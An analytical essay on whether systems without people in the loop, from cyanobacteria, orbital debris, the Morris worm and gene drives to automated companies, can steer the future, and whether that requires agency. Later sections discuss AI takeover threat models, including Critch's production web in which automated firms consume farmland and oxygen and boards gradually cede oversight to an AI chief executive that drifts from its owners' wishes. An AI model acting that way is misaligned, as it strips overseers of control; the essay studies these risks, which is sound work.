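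In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In another version, the machine is extremely good at organising production but cannot plan strategically. A person who wants power decides what to do at each critical point, hides the project from the authorities, and deploys the machine more widely. The result for everyone else could be just as bad. The computer worm Stuxnet involved a limited version of this division of labour. It damaged Iranian centrifuges, but people had gathered the intelligence, planned the operation and chosen the target.

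One objection is that this still involves agency. The person and the machine can plan and act together, so the pair is an agent even if the machine alone is not.

A defender can reply that it still matters whether a person or the machine does the planning. If a person has to direct the machine, the police may be able to find that person, and the person's communication with the machine may leave traces. A government can restrict who has access to the machine. One person can also direct only so many machines at once, a limit that would not apply to machines that plan for themselves.

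The reply gives good reasons to treat the two dangers differently, but it does not answer the objection. If the person and the machine together steer the future towards the person's goal, then an agent is doing the steering. The example does show that a machine can make an enormous difference without being an agent. The person chooses where to steer, but had the same ambition before the machine existed and could not achieve it.

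### What people can stop

People have opportunities to stop the effects of a system that works only through them. If depositors gave forecasts half as much attention, the 0.6 in the bank example would become 0.3, and the stable forecast would fall from 0.25 to about 0.14. People can also misread what they see, which makes a system's effects less predictable, though not necessarily smaller. For example, a voter who mistakes an 80% chance of winning an election for 80% of the vote may decide that there is no point in voting.

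A depositor who thinks the forecast is nonsense may still withdraw their money, because other depositors might believe it and the last people in the queue could lose their savings. Each depositor is free to ignore the forecast, but all of them would have to ignore it to stop it from having any effect.

A system that acts only through people can still have effects as large as anything people can do, including a great deal of damage. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The warning could do nothing by itself, but if he and his superiors had believed it, they might have started a nuclear war.

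## Processes that change the future with no person in the path

Stanislav Petrov could keep a false alarm from starting a war because the warning had to go through him. When a process has no person in its path, people can stop it only by intervening from outside, and they may not know there is anything to stop.

Flint claims in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* that no built system has power in its own right unless humans are among its building blocks. But engineers designed both of his examples, the rover and the clock, for an audience. Things that multiply, collide or leave waste behind are a harder test of this claim. For each, we need to know where it came from, whether people have to keep it going, whether its effects pass through people, and whether it reaches effect, leverage or steering.

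### Bacteria that changed the air

For nearly half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen, until cyanobacteria added it. These microbes use sunlight to split water, build sugars with the hydrogen, and release the oxygen as waste.

At first the oxygen did not accumulate. It reacted with iron dissolved in the sea and with gases from volcanoes, and the decay of dead cells used up most of what living cells had released. Oxygen could build up only if sediment buried enough dead cells before they decayed to leave more oxygen than the iron and gases could absorb. That happened between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation Event. Geologists disagree about how long cyanobacteria had been producing oxygen by then, with some estimating hundreds of millions of years.

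The best evidence for the date comes from sulphur. In 2000, James Farquhar and colleagues reported that very old rocks contain an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes. This mixture forms when ultraviolet light acts on sulphur gases in air with hardly any oxygen, and it disappears from younger rocks.

Some of the oxygen turned into ozone, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Cells that use oxygen can make about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, from one molecule of glucose, whereas fermentation yields two. Nearly all animals depend on this extra energy, although they appeared well over a billion years later, after oxygen had risen again. Oxygen was also poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time, but they left too few fossils for anyone to count the losses.

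Cyanobacteria evolved and transformed the future of life long before there were people to maintain them or mediate their effects, so a system can do this without human mediation. Their effect was clearly large, but it is unclear whether the first oxygen-producing cells had leverage in the repaired sense, because that depends on what would have happened if they had died. As far as biologists know, this kind of photosynthesis evolved only once, which gives them little basis for estimating whether another lineage would have evolved it later.

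One might object that the bacteria were agents. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for minimal agency. The system must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity rather than only react, and regulate that activity by a norm it can fail to meet, such as staying alive. A bacterium that swims towards food plausibly meets all three, as do the living cyanobacteria that glide towards light. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description, a much stricter condition that excludes bacteria.

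The dispute doesn't affect the oxygen example, because even if every cell was an agent looking for light, none was trying to change the atmosphere.

A process can have a target set, in Flint's sense, without anyone aiming at it. *Bistability of Atmospheric Oxygen and the Great Oxidation* (Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson, 2006) models the ancient atmosphere and finds two stable states, one with almost no oxygen and one with much more. Once there is enough oxygen for an ozone layer, the ozone slows the reactions that consume oxygen, so a small disturbance does not return the atmosphere to the low-oxygen state. If the model is right, the atmosphere steered its own oxygen level, but only in the weak sense that it settled back into a stable state after small disturbances, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a valley.

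### Collisions in orbit

In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978), NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how space debris could multiply. When two satellites collide, they break into fragments, each of which can hit something else. Kessler and Cour-Palais compared this with theories about how the asteroid belt grew, and calculated that a belt of debris could begin to form around the Earth before the end of the century.

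Whether the debris multiplies depends on how crowded the orbits are. Each collision needs two objects, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of collisions. Meanwhile, the thin upper atmosphere slows objects down until they fall out of orbit, and doubling the number of objects only doubles this loss. In an invented band of orbits with *N* objects, suppose that 1% fall out each year and collisions add *N*²/2,000,000 fragments:

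yearly change = *N*²/2,000,000 − *N*/100

With 10,000 objects, the band gains 50 a year and loses 100, so it slowly clears. With 30,000, it gains 450 and loses 300. Above the tipping point of 20,000, the debris grows even if nobody launches anything again. The real calculation is more complicated because a fleck of paint can't shatter a rocket and objects stay up far longer in high orbits than in low ones.

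Liou and Johnson (2006), in *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris*, used a NASA simulation to test whether part of the real environment was already past this point. With no launches after 2004, the simulated number of objects in low orbits stayed roughly level until about 2055, as new fragments replaced those that fell, and then rose.

The European Space Agency now runs a similar test in its yearly report on the space environment. ESA (2026) runs 100 simulations of 200 years without launches, assuming that explosions of old satellites and rockets die out within 18 years. The amount of debris in low orbits still tends to grow, whether the simulations start from the objects in orbit in 2005 or in 2025. According to ESA (2025), break-ups add pieces faster than the atmosphere removes them, so someone would have to remove debris to keep the chain reaction from escalating.

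There is plenty of material in orbit for a cascade of collisions. ESA estimates that in August 2024 there were 54,000 objects larger than 10 centimetres, only about 9,300 of them working satellites, and another 1.2 million between 1 and 10 centimetres. But explosions and other break-ups still produce more debris than collisions do, and the cascade takes centuries in simulations.

People launched the objects that become orbital debris, but the debris can cause collisions without anyone maintaining it or responding to it. In 2009, the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 hit Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and they broke into about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Iridium's operators might have moved their satellite if they had expected the collision, but missing a chance to intervene did not make them part of the process that caused it.

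Debris therefore affects the future without people. Its leverage, like that of the billiard balls, is doubtful because nudging one fragment might either prevent a collision or cause one, and the outcomes of the 100 simulations differ considerably. Removing many large objects would have a more reliable effect, since ESA attributes 65% of the total risk in low orbits to spent rocket stages, but that would not be a small change. The cascade also doesn't steer, because it scatters objects instead of bringing them to any narrow set of arrangements.

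### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It exploited bugs in two common network programs, guessed weak passwords, and moved between computers that were set up to accept logins from each other without a password. It spread without anyone having to open a message or start a program. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, by contrast, spread mainly when people opened an email attachment that looked like a love letter.

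Morris had his worm check whether a computer was already running a copy, so that it wouldn't fill the machine with copies. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it was infected, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same computer, and many machines slowed down until they were useless. According to the appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

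Nobody knows exactly how far the worm spread. The usual figure is 6,000 computers, a tenth of the about 60,000 then connected to the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was present when someone produced this figure by guessing both the number of computers and the share infected. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped fight the worm, counted about 2,000 infected computers within fifteen hours. The damage is also uncertain. In 1989, the US General Accounting Office estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million.

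Much of that cost was for staff who spent days finding and removing the worm, so it depended on human action even though the copying didn't. The worm's most lasting effect also depended on people. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks. The worm was gone within days. It ran only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere soon published fixes for the bugs.

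During those days, the worm had leverage over the computers it could attack. If Morris had changed "one in seven" to "one in seven hundred", the computers would probably have slowed down much less, wherever he had released the worm. The worm also steered a little. A restarted machine was soon infected again unless somebody had repaired it, so the network tended to return to the infected state. But the worm still depended on people, because the computers would have stopped if nobody had maintained them and supplied them with electricity.

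### Genes that break the rules of inheritance

An animal normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that more than half of the offspring inherit. Gene drives also occur naturally, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). One natural relative, the P element, copies itself to new places in an animal's DNA. It spread through the world's wild fruit flies during the twentieth century, but flies that laboratories collected before it spread lack it.

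Target Malaria is a research consortium that wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. Its drives rely on CRISPR, a system that cuts DNA at a chosen place:

1. A mosquito inherits the drive from one parent and the ordinary version of the gene from the other.
2. In the cells that give rise to its eggs or sperm, the drive produces a protein that cuts the ordinary version.
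3. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the matching stretch from its other chromosome, which contains the drive.
4. The cell now has two copies of the drive, so it passes the drive on to whatever offspring it produces.

Sometimes the cell simply joins the cut ends together. This usually leaves a small mutation that stops the protein from recognising the site, so the gene becomes resistant to the drive.

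Let *P* be the probability that the cell copies the drive successfully. A mosquito with one copy then passes it to a share (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring, which is 95% if *P* is 0.9. Suppose that mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm. If *d* is the drive's share of all copies of the gene and *w* is the ordinary version's share, then after one generation

new *d* = *d* + *P* × *d* × *w*

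Starting from a drive share of 10%, with *P* = 0.9, this gives:

| Generation | Drive | Ordinary version | Resistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 81.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 66.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 45.6% | 4.4% |

An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would stay at about 10%, but a drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. If carriers reproduce at *f* times the rate of other mosquitoes, a rare drive tends to spread when *f*(1 + *P*) is greater than 1. With *P* = 0.9, this holds even if the drive cuts their reproduction by 47%.

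### What a small release would do

The equation above describes a very large population, in which chance hardly matters. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used simulations in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* to study what would happen if only a few animals escaped. They modelled drives that alter a population instead of eliminating it, and assumed that carriers reproduce 10% less than others.

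In simulations that released 15 carriers into a population of 500, with a copying probability of only 0.5, the gene drive's share peaked at about 35% on average. Ten carriers almost guaranteed an invasion. With fewer, the drive sometimes disappeared by chance. Chance matters more for mosquitoes because each one produces many offspring at once, so releasing about seven mosquitoes would give the same chance of success as releasing one animal in the basic model.

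Noble and colleagues also simulated five groups of 100 animals, released the drive in one of them, and found that isolation gave little protection. If a single animal moved between groups every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to invade another group. Resistance before the release helped, but more than half of the gene copies had to be resistant to keep the drive's average peak frequency below 10%.

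This is good evidence for leverage, since repeating the same small release leads to a similar invasion nearly every time, as long as it includes enough animals. The evidence for steering is weaker. The drive can recover when someone removes some of its carriers, but in these simulations it does not usually take over completely. If resistant mosquitoes reproduce normally and carriers do not, the resistant version eventually outcompetes the drive. The drive has then changed the population permanently without keeping it in the state its designers wanted.

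Designers can make resistance less likely. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that Target Malaria's researchers built a drive that disrupts the *doublesex* gene and makes females sterile. It controlled mosquito populations in large cages over one year. In December 2025, the group published results for a version that also produces far more males than females. This version eliminated caged populations without generating resistance. Cage trials cannot establish how such a drive would fare across a continent, and Noble and colleagues note that a drive of this type might wipe out one population before it reached the next.

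Target Malaria stated in March 2026 that gene drive mosquitoes had never been released in the wild, and that it hoped to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reports the same position later in the year. It adds that Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and then ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria explained at the time that the suspended field studies used genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that no environmental releases are planned in Uganda.

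### Changing course after release

A gene drive is easy to retarget before release, because a designer can make the same machinery act on a different gene by changing the short guide sequence that directs where the protein cuts. Once released, the drive spreads to more insects than anyone could collect. The most direct way to change its course would then be to release another drive designed to overwrite it or cut it out, and Noble and colleagues call for research into such countermeasures.

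The drive also has no mechanism for detecting its location. New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warn that a self-propagating drive could spread by accident. Possums are a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a drive that worked as intended in New Zealand could be a disaster if it reached Australia.

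Some newer gene drive designs would spread only if carriers exceeded a threshold share of the population. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, studied several of these because standard self-copying drives have no mechanism to confine them. In Flint's terms, the threshold is the edge of the basin of attraction. A few stray carriers in a neighbouring country would be below the threshold, so the drive would die out there. People could also stop the drive by releasing enough ordinary animals to bring it back below the threshold. This would make it safer but less robust than a drive that needs only a few carriers to spread.

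### How Flint's claim fares

The cases differ in where people are needed and in how much power they support:

| | Origin | People needed for upkeep | People needed on the route | Grade supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen from cyanobacteria | Evolution | No | No | A vast effect; weak steering of the oxygen level, in a model |
| Orbital debris | Left over from launches | No | Not for collisions, but for most effects on Earth | Effect |
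| Morris worm | One programmer | Yes | Not for copying | Leverage and some steering, for a few days |
| Gene drive, if released | Laboratories | No | No | Leverage, and narrow steering of particular genes, in models and cages |

The cyanobacteria show that effects without people are possible, but Flint restricted his claim to things people have constructed. He could dismiss orbital debris on similar grounds. Engineers constructed the satellites, but nobody constructed the debris as a system, and it has no function or design that someone could adjust. This is a fair reading of his words, but it only narrows the claim. By-products can change the future as much as products can, so an account of what the future depends on has to include them.

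The worm fits his word "constructed" better, but his reply to it is stronger. The worm needed people to maintain the computers it ran on, as Google's search engine does, so, like the coal-fired power station, it is not a counterexample to his claim.

That reply does not work against gene drives. Mosquitoes feed, mate and repair themselves without help from engineers, and a released drive would last as long as enough of them carried it. The drive does rely on living organisms that people did not construct, but that should not stop it from counting as something people built. Courts rely on judges and bailiffs, whom nobody constructed either, and Flint still counts the justice system as something people built.

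Borrowing makes it harder to say how much of the system people built. In 1995, a rabbit-killing virus that Australian scientists were testing on an island off South Australia escaped to the mainland, probably carried by insects, and killed millions of rabbits. People had brought the virus to the island but had not designed it, so it does not refute Flint's claim, which is limited to "constructed" systems. A laboratory-made virus with the same effects would refute it.

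Flint's best reply is that he was writing about power over "the future of life on the planet". The worm had no such power. Debris has little, since most of its effects on Earth come from the loss of satellites that people use. A gene drive could meet this standard. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures that UA.News cites, and a drive that removed the main mosquitoes would save lives even if no one noticed the mosquitoes were gone. The number of lives saved would depend on how much malaria other species still carried, and the ecological effects are uncertain. But eliminating or permanently altering a species across a continent would change the future of life.

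If power means having an effect, Flint's claim is therefore false, because orbital debris keeps colliding without human involvement. If it means leverage over life on Earth, and the system has to be something people designed and put into use, none of these cases refutes the claim as of October 2026. Laboratories have built gene drives that work in cages, but researchers and governments have not yet agreed to release them. That lack of agreement, much more than any general need for human building-blocks, is why the claim remains unrefuted in this sense.

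This also affects the conclusion Flint drew about AI, since genetic engineers may release a powerful system without human building-blocks by 2030. His argument for paying attention to AI does not require AI to be the only such technology. His argument for concern relies on the expectation that people will keep improving these systems at every level and so gain power quickly. Gene drives fit that expectation less well, because researchers can improve the next design in a laboratory but cannot update the drives already in the wild.

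## Whether steering the future without people requires an agent

A gene drive could spread across a continent without people, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. But the evidence from models and cages supports only narrow steering, of particular genes. Steering the future in a broader sense, for example by keeping the climate within a certain range whatever happens, might be possible only for an agent. One argument for this has four premises:

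1. To have lasting power over the future, a system has to steer, because many different things will disturb whatever outcome it produces.
2. Steering against varied disturbances requires information about the world.
3. Using that information well requires a model of the world and a choice among actions.
4. Anything that has the information, the model and the choice is an agent.

### Changes that last without steering

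If a gene drive wiped out a species of mosquito, the drive would disappear along with its last carrier. The species would still be extinct a thousand years later, even with nothing keeping it that way, because no ordinary process reverses extinction. A system can therefore have a lasting effect on the future without steering it, and even without continuing to exist.

The first premise is more plausible for outcomes that don't last on their own. A central bank that wants to keep inflation at 2% has to respond to oil shocks, wars and bank failures, because each pushes inflation away from that target. The argument works best if it is about this kind of steering.

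### What an observation is worth

Physicists measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, its position has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it (2³ = 8). Steering the ball into one particular box reduces this entropy to zero.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. They prove that

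Δ*H*(observing) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*

Here Δ*H*(observing) is the entropy a controller removes when it can observe, Δ*H*(blind) is the most any controller could remove without observing, and *I* is the information the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit of that information lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the blind maximum.

How much a controller needs to observe depends on what it can do:

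- **Shuffling blindly.** Suppose the controller can only rearrange the boxes. However it does so, the ball is still equally likely to be in each position, so it removes no entropy. Choosing a rearrangement at random does not help either, since a random mixture of actions never does better than the best single action.
- **Shuffling after one observation.** The controller checks whether the ball is in the left four boxes. If it isn't, the controller swaps the left four with the right four. The ball is now certainly among the left four, so 2 bits remain. One bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.
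- **Tilting.** Now replace the boxes with eight marked positions on a smooth tray. Tilting the tray rolls the ball to the left end wherever it started. This removes all 3 bits without any observation.

Tilting brings many possible positions together into one, whereas shuffling only exchanges one position for another. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller with actions like tilting needs no information. But blind control that lowers entropy in one place must raise it by at least as much elsewhere.

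A system can therefore reach a fixed target without information, as Flint's ball in a valley does. Factories use the same principle to make jumbled screws face the same way. A vibrating bowl moves the screws along a ledge shaped so that only correctly turned ones can pass, and the others fall back into the bowl and go around again.

Suppose instead that the target moves. A lamp lights up at random above one of the eight positions, and the ball has to end up under it. Tilting the tray to the left now succeeds only one time in eight. To succeed every time, the controller needs 3 bits of information about which lamp is on.

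Controlling a chaotic system also requires observation. Touchette and Lloyd consider a system in which every available action spreads out the possible states. A controller can't hold such a system in place without observing it. If uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. This suggests that nothing could steer individual storms for long without observing them, although carbon dioxide from a power station can warm the climate without any information.

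The bound has two limitations. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, explains that the blind term must be the best result from any starting distribution. Observing a system changes what the controller knows about it, and a blind action that was useless before may then work well. The bound also covers only one step. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak, because it does not account for how earlier measurements can inform later actions. We therefore cannot use the bound to work out how much information a system would need to steer something for a century.

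### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true, it would strongly support the third premise.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and it does well if the outcome varies as little as possible. When two responses to the same state are equally good, a regulator might switch between them for no reason, but the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state. One can write it as a table listing the response to each state, and they count this correspondence as a model.

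*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, although their title claims that *every* good regulator is a model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more careful statement of theirs, limited to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism of their loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

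Even if the proof were flawless, it would show very little, because a table of responses is a weak kind of model. A thermostat's table has two rows: if the room is cold, turn the heater on, and if it is warm, turn it off. It contains nothing about insulation or the weather and can't predict the temperature an hour from now.

Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one that covers every good regulator. They start with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its surroundings stay within the good set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as its sensors receive new input.

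However, these beliefs may be trivial. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and Virgo and colleagues account for them by attributing trivial beliefs to them. They also stress that the model is part of how an observer chooses to interpret the system, though the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. If every regulator has a model in this sense, having one can't distinguish agents from thermostats.

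Simple systems can steer without foresight, but a richer model would let them steer better by acting before anything goes wrong. *On Controllability of AI* quotes an argument that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because removing every error would also remove the information it acts on. A thermostat has to let the room cool slightly before it turns on the heater, whereas someone who has read the forecast can turn it on in advance.

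### Systems that can reach many goals

A stronger result is available for systems that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any such system must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the system can eventually get from any state to any other.
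- The probabilities that govern the environment do not change over time.
- The system sees the whole state of the environment and has at least two actions to choose from.
- Someone can give the system any goal made of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such goals. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible system would.

An invented example shows roughly how the proof works. A robot can push a sticky door that opens with some fixed probability. We let it choose between two goals, having the door open at least 30 times in 100 pushes or fewer than 30 times, and it must commit to one with its first move. A competent robot will choose the more likely outcome. If we gradually raise the threshold from 30 and the robot switches to the second goal at about 40, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 40% of the time.

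For an event with true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the system does 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. A system that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error shrank about as fast as the theorem predicts as goals got longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to systems that see only part of their environment.

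The theorem supports the third premise, but only for generalists. It does not apply to a gene drive, which spreads one piece of DNA, or to a tree, which grows into one kind of organism, because neither has to succeed at thousands of goals that someone else sets. Richens and colleagues also prove that a system which only pursues immediate outcomes needs no model, since it can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. They claim only that this information is present in a generalist's behaviour, so the system might not use it to plan.

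### What counts as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one of the best-known tests of agency. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. If these predictions are reliable, the system is an agent in his sense. The stance works well for a chess program, but it adds nothing to what we can already predict about a falling stone from the law of gravity.

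Chan and colleagues mention two attempts to make this idea precise. One is *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system either as a device, by how it responds to each input, or as an agent, by what it optimises. An observer assigns an initial probability to each description and updates it after watching the system behave.

Suppose something moving towards the left end of a tray meets a barrier. If it is a device that merely rolls downhill, there might be a 10% chance of it going around the barrier. If it is an agent heading for the left end, the chance might be 90%. Each detour then multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by nine. An observer who began at 10 to 1 in favour of a device would, after three detours, be at about 73 to 1 in favour of an agent, though the result depends on the starting odds.

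*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a test that depends less on the observer. An agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep turning it on whenever the room was cold, whereas a person in the room would soon stop.

If we count the technician who maintains the thermostat as part of the system, though, the system passes, because the technician would rewire it. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem is unavoidable because we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, which involves choices such as where the system ends and what counts as its goal. As we saw earlier, where the system ends also affects whether its effects run through people.

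Chan and colleagues' account raises a different difficulty, because one of their four marks of agency is directness of impact. They define this as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". A hospital might use a program that orders supplies after a clerk approves each order. If the hospital drops the approval step, the program becomes more agentic on this account, even though its code hasn't changed.

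This makes the question partly circular, so it is better to set directness of impact aside and ask whether a system that acts on the world without people also needs goals, plans, or the ability to work out its own methods.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the best counterexample to the argument that steering the future without people requires an agent. It has shaped life for billions of years, mostly without people, and no one designed it. It needs only things that copy themselves and inherited differences, some of which affect how many copies survive.

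Suppose that carriers of a new variant leave 5% more offspring than other members of a population. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% each generation:

ratio after *t* generations = starting ratio × 1.05ᵗ

If 1% of the population are carriers at first, 99% will be after about 190 generations. If a disaster then reduces the carriers to 10%, their share climbs back to half in about 45 generations. This is steering in Flint's sense, since the population moves towards the same result from many starting points and recovers from disturbances. Selection has also led very different ancestors to similar results. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies separately.

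Selection also uses information about the world, which fits the second premise. Variants survive or disappear depending on how the environment affects their carriers, so a population's genes come to reflect the conditions its ancestors lived in. But selection has no model that predicts the future, and it does not compare possible actions before trying one. Richens and colleagues proved that certain short-sighted systems need no model, and selection resembles those systems.

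Because natural selection lacks foresight, it can leave design flaws in place. In the eyes of vertebrates, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind these cells. An engineer could redesign the vertebrate eye on paper, but selection would have to make the change through a series of living animals, each able to compete with its relatives. It usually can't pass through a long stretch of worse designs to reach a better one.

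Selection doesn't require agents, although many of the organisms it works through are agents. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues repeatedly copied the genetic material of a virus in test tubes. Shorter molecules were faster to copy, and over many rounds the molecules lost most of their length. The researchers had to supply the ingredients and transfer samples from tube to tube, but the competing molecules were not agents on any ordinary definition.

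Whether selection itself is an agent depends on the test. It does well on Kenton and colleagues' test because its "behaviour" would change if its effects changed. For example, if thick fur started to cool animals instead of warming them, selection in a cold climate would begin to favour thin fur. But by Dennett's test, treating selection as an agent adds little, because biologists can predict this change from rates of survival and reproduction without supposing that selection believes or wants anything.

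It is also unclear how much selection steers the future. It reliably moves particular traits towards whatever reproduces best under local conditions, but those conditions keep changing, partly because of evolution itself. Biologists disagree about how similar life would be if evolution started again. Selection is good evidence that a process can steer many features of the world without planning, but weaker evidence that such a process could limit the whole future to a narrow set of outcomes.

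### Processes that survive changes of membership

Unlike selection, some processes consist of planners and still seem to have a direction of their own. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front can change several times. The process is robust because the group still arrives, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does what.

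This affects how one might stop it. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Critch thinks the same could be true of the "production web", his imagined network of automated companies. Fixing or shutting down one company might accomplish little, because competitive pressure would push another into the same role.

Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a process that keeps returning events to the same course. The pressure removes slower ways of producing things and spreads faster ones, much as selection does with variants. By the end of Critch's story, the companies are using up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

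In another of his stories, two countries build systems to detect attacks and deter each other by threatening total retaliation. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a malfunction leads to a war that kills everyone. People make no difference to the outcome if they do exactly what the process demands. But Stanislav Petrov did not treat the warning he received as real, so history does not fully support the second version's assumption that people would follow their orders.

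Critch compares the two ways of looking at the production web to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body, and does not claim that his own description is the only correct one. Someone who looks at the agents will try to give each company strong preferences against harming people, while someone who looks at the process will try to reduce the pressure to compete. Critch considers both efforts worthwhile.

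Critch also explains how one could call such a process an agent, though he prefers not to. Its boundary would have to cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and it would have to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The walk to the restaurant plausibly meets both conditions, and his stories are compatible with calling such a process an agent.

### Whether the companies would still serve their owners

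Some of Critch's readers replied that the production web would be much less dangerous if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. Such a company would still automate, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. But competition explains why companies produce and invest, not why they would stop passing on the proceeds to their owners, or why an AI that served people would not try to grow more food when it became scarce.

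One possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people will lose to those that reinvest everything, though this may happen very slowly. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their returns, and one reinvests 95% and gives the rest to its owners. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that company will have grown about 6,900-fold. Its share of the economy will have fallen by less than a third, and its owners will have been very rich throughout.

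A defender of Critch's story could say that boards of directors lose control through small concessions. At first, a board meets regularly to correct the decisions of its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, as its competitors are doing. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. They end up with a result that none of them wanted, even though each board asked for every step it took.

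The critics would call that chief executive a failure too, because a system that satisfies its owners with each decision while moving steadily away from what they want is not really serving them. The critics can add that a handful of governments control most of the world's economy and military force, and have strong reasons to agree on limits if the alternative is their own destruction.

Both sides have a point, and the scenario seems to require failures in the individual systems and in the agreements between their owners. The most useful test for agency is to imagine changing all the companies' goals. If the future would then be very different, the companies are steering it; if it would be much the same, the competition between them is. This is a factual question, but nobody can test it because the economy in the scenario doesn't exist.

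Even if competition steers the future in the production web, it does so through companies that plan, so the example could not show that steering is possible without agents.

### Why agents might win anyway

The argument could fail as a proof and still be right about what tends to happen. Some writers on AI hold that agency is effective because, for almost any goal, it helps to gather knowledge, money and tools and then use them to gather more. They argue that systems that do this grow faster than others, and that systems that plan how to do it grow fastest. On this view, anyone who selects for power across a wide range of situations will get agents unless they make a substantial effort to avoid it.

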